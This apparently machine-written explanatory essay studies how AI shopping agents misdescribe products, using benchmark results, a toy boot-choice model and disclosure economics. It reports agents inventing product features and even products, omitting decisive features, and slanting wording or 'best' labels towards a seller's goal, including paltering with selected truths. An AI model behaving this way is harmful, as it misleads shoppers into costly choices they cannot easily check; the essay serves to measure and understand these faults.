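# Hallucinated and omitted item features in AI-generated summaries that people use to make choices

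## AI reports on options, and the ways they misdescribe them

An AI agent that helps people choose among products, films, hotels or treatments searches for options and writes a short text, here called a report, about the ones it finds. For example, someone shopping for hiking boots tells the agent her size, budget and preferred colour, and it writes a report on five pairs. She orders one pair based only on the report, without opening any of the product pages.

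*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a boot buyer like this one to introduce CoShop, a test in which an agent recommends clothes, films or books to a shopper played by a language model. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and writes a report on five items. The shopper picks one from the report alone. The right answer is the shopper's target item, which is the last thing a real customer in the data bought or rated highly.

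This set-up yields two scores. Recall at k is the share of cases in which the target is among the k items the agent recommends (five in CoShop), and team accuracy is the share in which the shopper picks the target. Team accuracy cannot be higher than recall. When OpenAI's gpt-5.2 recommended clothes from the retailer H&M, recall was 65% and team accuracy was 56%. The shopper therefore chose something else in roughly one in seven of the cases where the agent's report included the right garment.

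An agent's search can succeed and the shopper can still choose badly, because the shopper sees only the agent's text. The agent may have read every detail in the catalogue, but the shopper loses any detail that it leaves out or gets wrong. Even when a detail is included, such as the width of a boot, a shopper who has never thought about it may not be able to use it. Saracay and colleagues separated these two causes by rerunning the final choice with complete descriptions in place of the agent's text.

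### Omissions, invented features and biased emphasis

Suppose the shop's own data on the five pairs, the items' records, look like this (the boots are imaginary; lug depth is the depth of the tread on the sole):

| Boot | Price | Fit | Lug depth | Waterproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 | narrow | 5 mm | yes |
| B | $150 | wide | 5 mm | yes |
| C | $135 | wide | 4 mm | no |
| D | $190 | wide | 4 mm | yes |
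| E | $120 | narrow | 3 mm | no |

The buyer wants waterproof boots for under $160, and she has wide feet. She should buy B.

An omission is a feature that is in the item's record but not in the report. If the agent gives the price, lug depth and waterproofing of every pair but not the fit, A and B look identical except that A is $10 cheaper, so she buys A and finds that it pinches. Saracay and colleagues point out that a new hiker may not realise that boots run narrow or wide, so she has no reason to ask.

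An invented feature is a value that the agent states but the record contradicts or does not support. Suppose the agent gets everything else right but writes that C is waterproof. C now seems to have all she wants for $15 less than B, and she discovers that it isn't waterproof when she first crosses a stream. Agents often make such claims by guessing from a product's name. For example, an agent might guess that a boot is waterproof because its name includes "Storm". *Shopping Companion* (2026), a test of shopping agents, used a language model to sort 69 failed runs by cause. In the largest group, 27 runs, the agent had asserted features such as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe" without confirming them on the product page, typically because the title suggested them.

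Biased emphasis means wording, ordering or selecting true facts in a way that favours one option more than its features justify. Here the agent might say nothing false about either pair, but open with A, spend three sentences on it and call its narrow shape "a close, precise fit", then mention B only at the end, as a wide boot costing "a full $150".

This fault sounds vague, but Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, found a way to measure it. They gave language models six facts bearing on a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. Each model wrote the summary twice: once under a neutral instruction, and once in the role of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The researchers then compared the two texts on five counts: which facts survived, how much space each side got, which side came first, whether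 the numbers were still there, and how the wording coloured the facts. The score for space, for instance, is

$$\frac{T^{+}-T^{-}}{T^{+}+T^{-}}$$

where $T^{+}$ is the amount of text on favourable facts and $T^{-}$ the amount on adverse ones. A boot that gets 60 words of praise and 20 words on its drawbacks scores 0.5; equal treatment scores 0. For wording, their example is an $8,900 maximum that turns into "just $8,900".

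Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, Giannouris and colleagues found that the institution's goal mostly affected the order and wording of facts, and hardly affected which facts the models included. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the same balance of favourable and adverse facts under both instructions, but its wording score moved by about 0.2 towards the institution's goal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers measured only the texts, so their results don't show how many decisions such a shift would change.

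The phrase "beyond what its features justify" makes the definition hard to apply, since a firm recommendation is no fault when the product deserves it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real product questions to three consumer services, three times each. Among the answers that recommended something, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79%, Google's Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT called some product the "best" in 73%, against 43% and 48% for the other two. Those percentages alone cannot show bias, but the repeated questions give stronger evidence. For between 27% and 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the label "best" appeared in some of the three answers and not in others, though only a few hours separated them. The products on sale can hardly have changed in that time,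 so something besides their features must have determined whether an answer called one of them the best.

The categories overlap. An agent that omits the drawbacks of option A but includes those of option B also slants the comparison.

An agent can invent a feature of a real pair of boots, or it can invent the boots themselves. The error analysis in *AgenticShop* (2026), another test of shopping agents, found both kinds of error. Some agents linked to product pages that did not exist and used what they knew about the user to write detailed explanations for them. Others linked to real products but gave the wrong price, and told the user that an item was within budget when it was not. Saracay and colleagues also found invented items during the conversation stage. Anthropic's claude-haiku-4.5 showed the shopper items that were not in the catalogue in 47% of conversations, while gpt-5.2 and claude-sonnet-4.6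 never did. An invented item is usually discovered early because nobody can buy it, but a shopper may order, receive and wear a real pair of boots before discovering that a feature was invented.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

A false statement gives the reader something to check. Anyone who doubts that "Boot C is waterproof" can look for the word in the shop's listing. Providers recommend this kind of check. In *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI concedes that the tool may get details such as price and availability wrong, and it sends buyers to the merchant's site for accurate ones. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells users to click the supporting links and to check important information in more than one place.

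Advice like that does little against an omission. If the agent hasn't mentioned width, the buyer has no statement about width to doubt. She might still come across the word "narrow" when confirming the price in the listing for A, but she would have to open the listing, notice the word and see that it mattered. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who saw AI summaries were less likely to click on the links that followed.

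Omissions are also harder to count. A researcher can find invented features by comparing each statement with the record, but to count omissions they must also decide which of the missing features the report should have included. In CoShop's H&M data, an average of about 37 features apply to a shopper's target garment, so a complete account of five such garments would list more than 180 values, including details such as neckline and whether the hood is detachable. Every readable report therefore omits most of the record, and nearly all of those omissions are harmless. The harmful ones are of features that would have distinguished the right item for the buyer from its rivals.

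### Faithfulness and effect on the choice

Evaluators can ask whether a report is faithful to its source or whether its faults change what the reader chooses. These questions are easy to confuse. Checking faithfulness requires only the report and its source, while finding the effect on the choice also requires a reader who is choosing and some idea of what that reader would have chosen with full information.

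In the boots example, the report's factual accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on the buyer's choice. If the agent lists D at $180 when the record has $190, the error makes no difference, because D is over the $160 budget either way. If the agent leaves out the fit of all five pairs, the buyer ends up with boots that hurt, even though a fact-checker would find nothing wrong in the report.

Some evidence suggests that misleading truths can harm people more than unsupported claims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) labelled an assistant's answers for four habits, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selected truths), and estimated how much each lowered the user's utility, a score for how well things turned out for the user. It compared these estimates before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step in which people's ratings of its answers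 shape a model. Before that step, paltering and unverified claims did about equal damage. Afterwards, the loss associated with paltering had grown from 0.49 to 0.89, and it was the most harmful of the four. These are regression estimates for one assistant set-up, so I would not rely on the exact sizes, but their direction suggests that fact-checking alone may not protect buyers.

A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. *ShoppingComp* (2025), for example, grades finding products and writing the report as separate tasks, which helps to locate a fault but does not show whether the fault would change anyone's choice. Team accuracy measures the choice but can miss faults in the report, because a shopper who picks at random from five items will hit the target one time in five when it is among them, however bad the report.

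### The kinds of report in use in 2026

Chatbots write the reports closest to the boots case. OpenAI launched shopping research in ChatGPT in November 2025. The user describes a need, answers some questions and, after a few minutes, receives a buyer's guide with the top products, their main differences and the trade-offs. ChatGPT also shows products in ordinary answers. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT may simplify merchants' titles and descriptions and add labels such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI does not verify these labels, and says "Budget-friendly" might mean only that reviewers often mention good value, though a buyer could easily take it to mean that the price is the lowest. Google offers something similar in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* describes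 side-by-side tables that combine product data with points from reviews, such as how a moisturiser feels on the skin.

Shops also have their own assistants. The largest is probably Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which replaced an earlier assistant called Rufus. Amazon says it offers side-by-side comparisons, custom shopping guides and AI overviews on product pages. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that the launch in May 2026 put the assistant in the main search bar, so shoppers don't need to open a separate chatbot. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported that by the end of October Amazon counted more than 400 million users over 12 months, a period that began when the assistant was still Rufus. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said at the same time that few customers yet do much shopping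 through outside agents. Jassy has an interest in this being true, but if he is right, many of the reports that Amazon's customers read come from the company that sells the goods.

Summaries of customer reviews are shorter and usually cover a single item. On many product pages, Amazon shows an AI-written paragraph that begins "Customers say" and summarizes the reviews. Wang and colleagues reproduce one for a camera that covers picture quality, autofocus, reliability, battery life and ease of use in four sentences. Because the source is opinions rather than a specification, a summary can be faithful to the reviews but wrong about the camera if the reviewers were wrong.

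The AI answers above ordinary search results reach the most people. Pichai (2026) reports in *I/O 2026* that Google's AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, though that figure covers searches of every kind. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran their product questions through Google Search, they recovered an overview from 38% of the searches. Google reports in *What this year’s Black Friday trends say about how people shop* that shoppers used AI around Black Friday (27 November 2026) to compare options, make sense of reviews and weigh trade-offs, and that Gemini received 190% more prompts along the lines of "is this a good deal?" than a year before.

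## What a missing or false feature does to a choice in theory

A small model is enough to put numbers on these faults. The shopper has a preference state, the set of features on which she has so far formed a preference. She reads the report and gives each item one point for every feature in that set whose stated value is the one she wants. Then she picks the item with the most points, choosing at random if several tie. The score of item $x$ is

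$$s(x)=\sum_{f\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[r_f(x)=w_f\right]$$

where $S$ is her preference state, $w_f$ is the value she wants on feature $f$, and $r_f(x)$ is the value the agent gives for item $x$. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a feature that the agent leaves out earns nothing. If $m$ items share the top score and the right one is among them, she picks it with probability $1/m$. Saracay and colleagues built their CoShop shopper on much the same idea, though there a language model makes the pick.

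### Five boots and four reports

In a new set of five boots, all are waterproof and under $150, but only C comes in a wide fit. The shopper wants all three features, so she should buy C. The table gives each boot's score under four reports.

| What the agent writes | A | B | C | D | E | Chance of choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, correctly | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Nothing about width | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
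| Every feature, but A is falsely "wide" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| A is falsely "wide", and C's width is missing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The agent has found C in every row, so recall is 100% throughout and the losses all come from the text.

The omission makes C look no better than the other boots, whereas the false claim makes one other boot look as good as C. If the agent wrongly calls $k$ of the other boots wide, the shopper picks C with probability $1/(1+k)$. It would take four false claims to lower this probability as much as saying nothing about width does. In the bottom row, A looks better than every other boot, so the shopper is certain to buy the wrong pair instead of having to guess.

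Suppose now that the agent leaves width out of 30% of its reports and gets everything else right. The shopper's average chance of choosing C is

$$0.7\times 100\%+0.3\times 20\%=76\%$$

With $n$ items and an omission rate of $p$, the average is $1-p(1-1/n)$, so it would fall to 73% with ten boots instead of five. If 30% of reports instead contained the false claim about A, the average would be 85%, and if they contained both faults, it would be 70%. The same fault rate can therefore lower the average by 15, 24 or 30 percentage points, so a count of faults is a poor measure of their effect.

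The model counts a blank as a mismatch, an assumption that matters when the agent gives the width of some boots but not others. Suppose it correctly calls A, B, D and E narrow but leaves out C's width. All five boots then have two points, and the shopper picks C 20% of the time. If she gave half a point for a blank, C would have 2.5 points and she would pick it every time. Half a point would not be enough for C in the bottom row, where A has three points. Experiments would have to test how people actually treat a blank.

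### How a "top pick" label settles a tie

When the agent omits width, all five boots tie, and a shopper may well take whichever one the agent calls its "top pick". A shopper who does this will get C if the agent gives C that label, but not if it gives the label to A.

When $m$ items tie and one of them is right, following the label beats guessing if the agent labels the right item more than $1/m$ of the time. An agent that has read the full record and knows that she needs a wide fit could make up for its own omission by labeling the right boot. An agent that labels one of the tied boots at random leaves her chance of choosing the right one at 20%. Some real labels may be partly random. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saw "best" appear in some answers and not in others when they repeated the same question a few hours apart.

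When the report is complete, a label on A doesn't affect a shopper who uses labels only to break ties, because C is a point ahead. If she counts the label as one point, A and C tie, and her chance of choosing C falls to 50%. If she counts it as two points, she buys A.

Economists who study persuasion build a similar tie-break into their models, assuming that a receiver with no preference between two actions takes the one the sender wants. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) call this a textbook assumption in *Information Design with Large Language Models*. They also distinguish signals from framing. A signal depends on the facts, as when an agent writes "top pick" only beside the boot that suits the buyer. Framing is a message the sender chooses before seeing the facts, but it still shifts what the receiver believes. Their example is a slogan that a clothing brand uses for a whole product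 line. A label that always went to the same brand of boot, whatever the boot was like, would also be framing.

Dütting and colleagues prove that if the signals stay fixed, a slight change in the receiver's belief due to framing can make the sender's payoff jump. The boots example has the same kind of jump. When all five boots tie, a nudge of 0.01 points towards A reduces the chance of choosing C from 20% to zero. With a complete report, even a nudge of 0.9 points doesn't change the choice.

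### When a fault is harmless

The shopper's choice depends only on the differences between scores. C's lead over a rival $x$ is

$$s(C)-s(x)=\sum_{f\in S}\left(\mathbf{1}[r_f(C)=w_f]-\mathbf{1}[r_f(x)=w_f]\right)$$

If a shopper has no preference about a feature, that feature is not in $S$ and so is not in the sum. For example, if she has no preference about lug depth, her choice will not change when the agent omits or invents it.

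Leaving out a feature that every boot shares doesn't change the ranking, as long as the agent leaves it out for all of them. If it omits waterproofing for all five pairs, every score drops by one and C still wins. But if it calls A, B, D and E waterproof and doesn't mention waterproofing for C, C drops to two points and ties with the rest, even though all five pairs are waterproof.

A fault is also harmless if C's lead is larger than the fault's effect. Suppose the shopper also wants blue boots, and only C is blue. C now leads by two points, so she still chooses it if the agent omits width or falsely calls A wide. Even with both faults from the bottom row, she has a 50% chance of choosing C. Faults therefore do the most damage among close rivals. A good search tends to produce close rivals, because all five boots it returns meet most of the request.

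"Harmless" here means only that the fault leaves the choice unchanged. A shopper who has wide feet but has never thought about boot widths will choose C 20% of the time, whether or not the report includes width. The omission is therefore harmless by this measure, even though she buys boots that pinch 80% of the time. The model also holds her preference state fixed, but a line about width might have made her realise that it mattered.

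### Why losing information cannot help, and misplaced trust can hurt

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives a general answer to whether a report with gaps could ever be better than a complete one. It compares sources of information, which Blackwell called experiments. He counted one source as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it could attain any result attainable with the other. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the poorer source from the richer one by adding random noise. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls the poorer source a garbling of the richer.

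To prove this, suppose the shopper has a complete report. She could cover up the line about width at random 30% of the time, and then choose exactly as she would have with a report from the agent with the 30% omission rate. She can therefore achieve anything with complete reports that she can achieve with incomplete ones.

In matrix form, let the rows stand for which of the five boots is wide and the columns for what the agent writes. With complete reports, the agent always names the right boot, so the matrix is the $5\times5$ identity matrix $M$. Omission is a $5\times6$ matrix $Q$, with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.3 in every row of a sixth column for "no width given". The product $MQ$ describes the reports with omissions. No matrix of probabilities (no negative entries, and each row adding up to 1) turns $MQ$ back into $M$, since nobody can work out from a blank which boot was wide.

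Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for sources with finitely many outcomes, and extends it to sources with infinitely many. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. If one report omits width and another omits waterproofing, neither is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the buyer.

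The theorem assumes that the chooser knows how the agent produces its reports, including how often it leaves things out, and that she updates her beliefs correctly. It also assumes that reading takes no effort, so it doesn't show that an agent should send 180 feature values to someone shopping on a phone.

A shopper who knows how often an agent's reports are false, and takes that into account, is on average no worse off with a report than without one. Suppose one of five boots is wide. The agent always names one boot as the wide one and is wrong with probability $e$, with its errors spread evenly over the other four. The shopper does best to follow the agent if $e$ is below 80%, and to pick one of the other boots if $e$ is above 80%. If the agent is always wrong, she can rule out the boot it names and choose among the other four, which gives her a 25% chance of getting the wide one, compared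 with 20% with no report.

A shopper who simply trusts the agent has no such protection. Her chance of getting C is $1-e$, which falls to zero if the agent is always wrong. The same thing happens in the bottom row of the table, where she would have done better to pick a box at random.

It might seem that an agent has to be dreadful before trusting it is worse than having no report, since $e$ must exceed 80%. But that figure assumes that she has to buy something. Suppose she can also walk away. Let boots that fit be worth $G$ to her, let boots that pinch cost her $L$, and let walking away be worth zero. Trusting the agent gives her on average

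$$(1-e)G-eL$$

which is negative once $e$ exceeds $G/(G+L)$. If a bad pair costs her as much as a good pair gains her, the threshold is 50%. If it costs three times as much, the threshold is 25%. In both cases she would have walked away without a report, because a one-in-five chance of a good fit isn't worth the risk. For a hotel booking that she can't cancel, or a medical treatment, the loss could be many times the gain, and a fairly low error rate would be enough to make trust a mistake.

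### What a sceptical reader infers from silence

According to a well-known argument in economics, omissions should do no harm, because buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the box for free. He can be vague but cannot lie. If he prints nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with even three apples he could have printed "at least three". If he prints "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said so and charged more. He gains nothing by being vague, so he prints the true number.

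For example, suppose that boxes hold 0, 50 or 100 apples with equal probability and that no seller labels them. Buyers will pay for 50 apples, the average. Sellers with 100 can get more by labelling their boxes, so they do. The unlabelled boxes now hold 25 on average, so sellers with 50 label theirs too, and only empty boxes remain unlabelled. Economists call this unravelling. Under Grossman's assumptions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

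Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything concealed is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to report everything.

If each of the five boots came with a description by its own maker, a shopper could infer that a boot with no stated width is narrow, because the maker of a wide boot would want people with wide feet to know about it.

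The argument holds only if the seller's statements are true, or easy to check after the sale, and cost next to nothing to make. The seller must know the facts, buyers must know that he does, and he must profit from standing out from worse sellers. Buyers must also notice that something is missing and draw the conclusion. In Milgrom's model, they can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know." *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists three obstacles from earlier work: buyers may not know whether the seller has any evidence, disclosure may be costly, and buyers may be naive.

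An AI agent's accidental omissions break the link between silence and bad news. Suppose that each boot has a one-in-five chance of being wide, independently of the others. If a seller who knows the width says nothing, the chance that the boot is wide is zero. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the seller doesn't know the width. He says nothing if he doesn't know or if the boot is narrow, so the chance that a boot with no stated width is wide is

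$$\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8}\approx 7\%$$

If an agent accidentally omits the width 30% of the time, regardless of what the width is, the chance is still the 20% it was before the shopper read anything.

The calculation for the seller who may not know follows the logic of Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which examines why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes Dye's explanation that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is withholding information or has none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds a similar failure with trading records. Someone with poor early returns can drop them and pass for someone with a shorter record, because nobody can prove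 that they have no more evidence.

When omissions are accidental, scepticism can also do harm. In the earlier example, the agent calls A, B, D and E narrow and leaves out C's width. A sceptic concludes that all five boots are narrow, and either buys nothing or picks at random. A shopper who knows that the agent omits things by accident sees that only C could still be wide, and buys it.

Invented features violate the assumption that statements are true. In the bottom row of the table, a reader who distrusts only omissions believes that A is wide, assumes that C is narrow, and buys A. Grossman's sellers back their statements with a warranty, so a buyer can return a diamond that weighs less than the seller promised. The shopper may also be able to return her boots, but the shop never told her that they were wide.

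The length of a report also matters. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a disclosure cost stops unravelling only if it is so large that some senders would rather let people believe the worst than bear it. Half a line about width is too small a burden for that, but a full account of five boots would exhaust most readers. Milgrom also covers the case of a buyer who can take in only $k$ facts. He finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. If a salesman with ten comparable test scores quotes a 9 and two 8s, the buyer should assume that the other seven are 8 or lower. A reader could sensibly draw the same inference from an agent's short report if the agent chose the most flattering facts about each boot. The inference would be wrong if the agent just used the facts that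 come first in the shop's listing.

An agent doesn't necessarily gain from full disclosure either. Ali and colleagues study settings in which the sender never profits from revealing everything, such as a buyer who would face a higher price if the seller knew how much she was willing to pay. Under some further conditions, they find equilibria that range from full disclosure to none. An independent agent that earns the same whichever boot sells has no financial reason to mention or hide C's width. A shop's own assistant may have a reason to hide it if the shop makes more money on A than on C. Its silence could be an accident or a sales tactic, and a shopper can't tell how suspicious to be unless she knows how often each occurs.

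## How often AI reports omit or invent features

Researchers find out how often agents misdescribe items by comparing each report with the records of the items in it. They split the text into single claims, such as "waterproof" or "$150", and look up each claim in the record. They then list the features that matter to the buyer and count how many of them the agent stated. This gives two scores:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{stated features that are true}}{\text{all stated features}}\qquad\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{relevant features that are stated}}{\text{all relevant features}}$$

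Suppose a buyer cares about four features of a boot: price, fit, weight and waterproofing. The agent describes its price, weight, waterproofing, colour, lining and lug depth. It gets only the lug depth wrong, so accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. It covers three of the four features she cares about, so completeness is 75%. If it had been wrong only about waterproofing instead, accuracy would still be 83%, but completeness would be 75% if false statements count as coverage and 50% if they don't.

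An agent can often raise its accuracy score by lowering its completeness score, or the reverse. If an item has four features and the agent states only the price, its summary will probably be 100% accurate but 25% complete. Including more features makes the summary more complete but gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. A researcher who publishes only accuracy therefore rewards agents for writing less.

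The error rate also depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose an agent states five features for each of five boots, gets 95% of its statements right, and makes errors independently. Its error rate is 5% per statement, but about 72% of its reports contain at least one error, and the average report contains 1.25.

Most audits measure only accuracy, since measuring completeness means deciding which features are relevant.

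### Checking reports against experts' requirements

*ShoppingComp*, by researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, is an exception. It first appeared in November 2025, and its current version includes OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among the models tested. The test has 145 shopping questions, which 35 experts spent more than 1,000 hours preparing. For each question, experts and language models drafted a list of requirements, which human annotators then corrected. For example, a request for a rice cooker for a family of three or four became a requirement for a capacity of around 3 litres. The models being tested could search Google and read web pages, and each answered every question five times.

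Two of the scores come close to measuring completeness and accuracy. Scenario coverage compares the needs identified in the report with those on the experts' list. Its recall, the share of listed needs that appear in the report, measures omission. Rationale validity is the share of cases, across the requirements and recommended products, in which the report's reasoning is factually correct and sound. It mainly measures falsehood.

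| Who wrote the report | Listed needs covered | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 97.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| ChatGPT deep research | 93.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 31.2% | 80.6% |

GPT-5.2 matched the experts on valid reasoning but missed 10% of the listed needs, about five times as many as the experts missed. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed more than two-thirds of the needs, though four-fifths of its reasoning was valid. Judged on reasoning alone, it would rank above GPT-4o. ChatGPT deep research, which browses many more pages than an ordinary chatbot, covered slightly more needs than GPT-5, but its reasoning about the products was less reliable.

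Coverage measures the share of a buyer's needs that the agent acknowledges. An agent can acknowledge that the buyer has a small kitchen but leave out the washing machine's width, so 90% coverage doesn't mean that the report includes 90% of the relevant features.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the reports, using Google Search to check facts. It agreed with human graders on 94.5% of individual decisions about reports. Its 5.5% disagreement rate is not much smaller than the 8.3% of GPT-5.2's reasoning that it marked invalid, so a difference of one or two percentage points between models means little. Gemini agreed with people on only 75.6% of whole questions, because one wrong decision could change the verdict on a report.

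The choice of judge can also change the scores. On a separate measure of how well the recommended products met the requirements, GPT-5 scored 49% when Gemini was the judge and 37% when DeepSeek was. All three judges tested ranked the models in the same order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the rates.

The most worrying results come from 48 questions in which experts had hidden a safety hazard, such as using a metal container in a microwave. To pass, an agent had to recognise the danger and respond with a warning or a safer alternative. GPT-5.2 passed 35% of these questions, GPT-5 37%, Gemini 3 Pro 28% and GPT-4o 13%, while human experts passed 77%. GPT-5.2 scored this low even though it reasoned correctly about products more than 90% of the time. In most of the failures, the agent presumably made a recommendation without the warning it needed.

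### Checking claims against a shop's catalogue

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, September 2026) looked more closely at false claims. It tested eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 20 to 35 billion parameters. Each model served as the shopping agent in 160 conversations in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, who had a hidden shopping list.

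The researchers had a language model extract each concrete claim from the agent's messages and sort it into one of three types:

- An action claim, such as "I've added it to your cart", counts as false if the agent's log contains no matching action.
- A numeric claim about price, stock or the cart total goes to a program, which compares it with the shop's data.
- An attribute claim, such as "dishwasher-safe", goes to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads the catalogue entry and labels the claim supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded.

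The last type, unsupported attribute claims, is the closest to an invented feature. The rate of these claims ranged from 5.0% for Qwen3.6 27B to 25.2% for Qwen3 30B. Numeric errors were rarer, from 1.1% for Gemma 4 31B to 4.5% for Gemma 4 26B. An agent can copy a price directly from a catalogue field, but it often has to reword a description, which gives it more opportunity to embellish.

GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, both from 2025, had attribute error rates of 23.6% and 25.2%. The other six models, all from 2026, had rates between 5.0% and 6.3%. That looks like rapid progress, particularly within the Qwen family, though eight models are too few to establish a trend. Even at 5%, a report with 25 descriptive claims would contain one or two unsupported ones on average.

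Qwen3 30B also looked things up least, making 15 tool calls per conversation compared with about 25 for the typical agent. A lack of searching may partly explain why agents invent features, and the 27 failed runs in *Shopping Companion* in which agents asserted unconfirmed features are consistent with this. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS made about 25 calls and had nearly as many unsupported attributes as Qwen3 30B.

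The attribute rates depend on a judge that nobody has calibrated against human ratings. When Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde had GPT-5.4 rescore 300 conversations from two of the agents, its overall hallucination scores were about five percentage points worse on average than the original judge's. That difference is as large as the best models' attribute error rate. Changing the judge probably wouldn't remove the gap between 5% and 25%, but it could remove the difference between 5.0% and 6.3%.

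The study does not measure omissions. Its hallucination score is the number of false or unsupported claims divided by the number of claims that could be checked, so it does not count an agent's failure to mention a feature such as width.

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com and two universities, used a better-validated judge but a coarser scale. The judge, GPT-5.5, scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the accuracy of its recommendations and for the quality of its reasons. In a sample of 150 sessions, its scores exactly matched people's in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the criterion. GPT-5 averaged 1.41 for accuracy and 1.33 for reasons, and GPT-4o averaged 0.71 and 0.75. These averages don't show how often the models omitted or invented features, because a reply may lose a point for either fault.

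### What a shop can achieve with a narrow task

The lowest error rates come from a working system at Flipkart, a large Indian online shop. *Bridging Search and CRM* (Kulkarni, Pooja A. and Shah, 2026) describes an agent that recommends phones to customers who searched for something like "best smartphones" and clicked on nothing. It sends each customer two or three suggestions on WhatsApp. Flipkart's staff checked 2,218 recommendations that the agent made from 730 searches using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these results, from August 2026, all the specifications were right in 99.1% of recommendations, and the launch date was right in 99.2%.

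The staff compared details such as memory, storage, battery and camera with Flipkart's product page, and failed the whole recommendation if any detail didn't match. About 20 of the 2,218 recommendations failed. If each recommendation gave four specifications and errors were independent, the accuracy per specification would be about 99.8%.

Flipkart's design helps to explain these figures. The agent finds promising phones in web reviews, matches them to the shop's catalogue and replaces the web specifications with the catalogue's. A second agent compares every claim with the record and drops any phone that fails, so the staff saw only phones that had passed this check. Phones are also an easy case, since the catalogue already lists their memory and battery size as separate values, and a WhatsApp message has little room for description. Staff who relied on Flipkart's product page would also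 have accepted any specification that was wrong in the catalogue.

The specification check only catches false statements, so a message that left out the battery size would pass if everything in it was correct. Kulkarni and colleagues ran a separate check that partly captures omissions. If a customer searched for the "latest" phones, the message had to include the launch date, and if they asked about an "offer" or "discount", it had to include the discount details. Because space was short, the message also broke the rule if it included these details when the customer hadn't asked for them.

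About 2,200 recommendations went through this check, and 8.5% broke a rule. When the researchers ran the same agents in a fixed sequence, without a central agent to coordinate them, 35.4% did. They attribute the difference to instructions losing their effect as each agent passed its output to the next. It is unclear how many of the violations were omissions, but even the lower figure is about nine times the rate of recommendations with a wrong specification, so this system was better at stating facts correctly than at selecting the right ones.

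### How omissions begin before the agent writes

An agent can only report what it has looked up. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab to study what agents look up. Eight language models chose between coffee products in the shop and had to request each piece of information separately, so the researchers could see exactly what each model had looked at. Market Business News describes the results from Wadi and Ma's working paper, which they revised in October 2026.

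Suppose one bag costs $9.20 and holds 250 grams, and another costs $9.90 and holds 340 grams. The first has the lower price but costs more per 100 grams, at $3.68 against $2.91. An agent that requests only the prices will mistake the first bag for the better deal. Any report it writes will omit the weights because it never had them.

Wadi and Ma varied whether the goal was stated clearly as the lowest price per weight or worded more vaguely, and whether each inspection was free or cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the lowest unit price.

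| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

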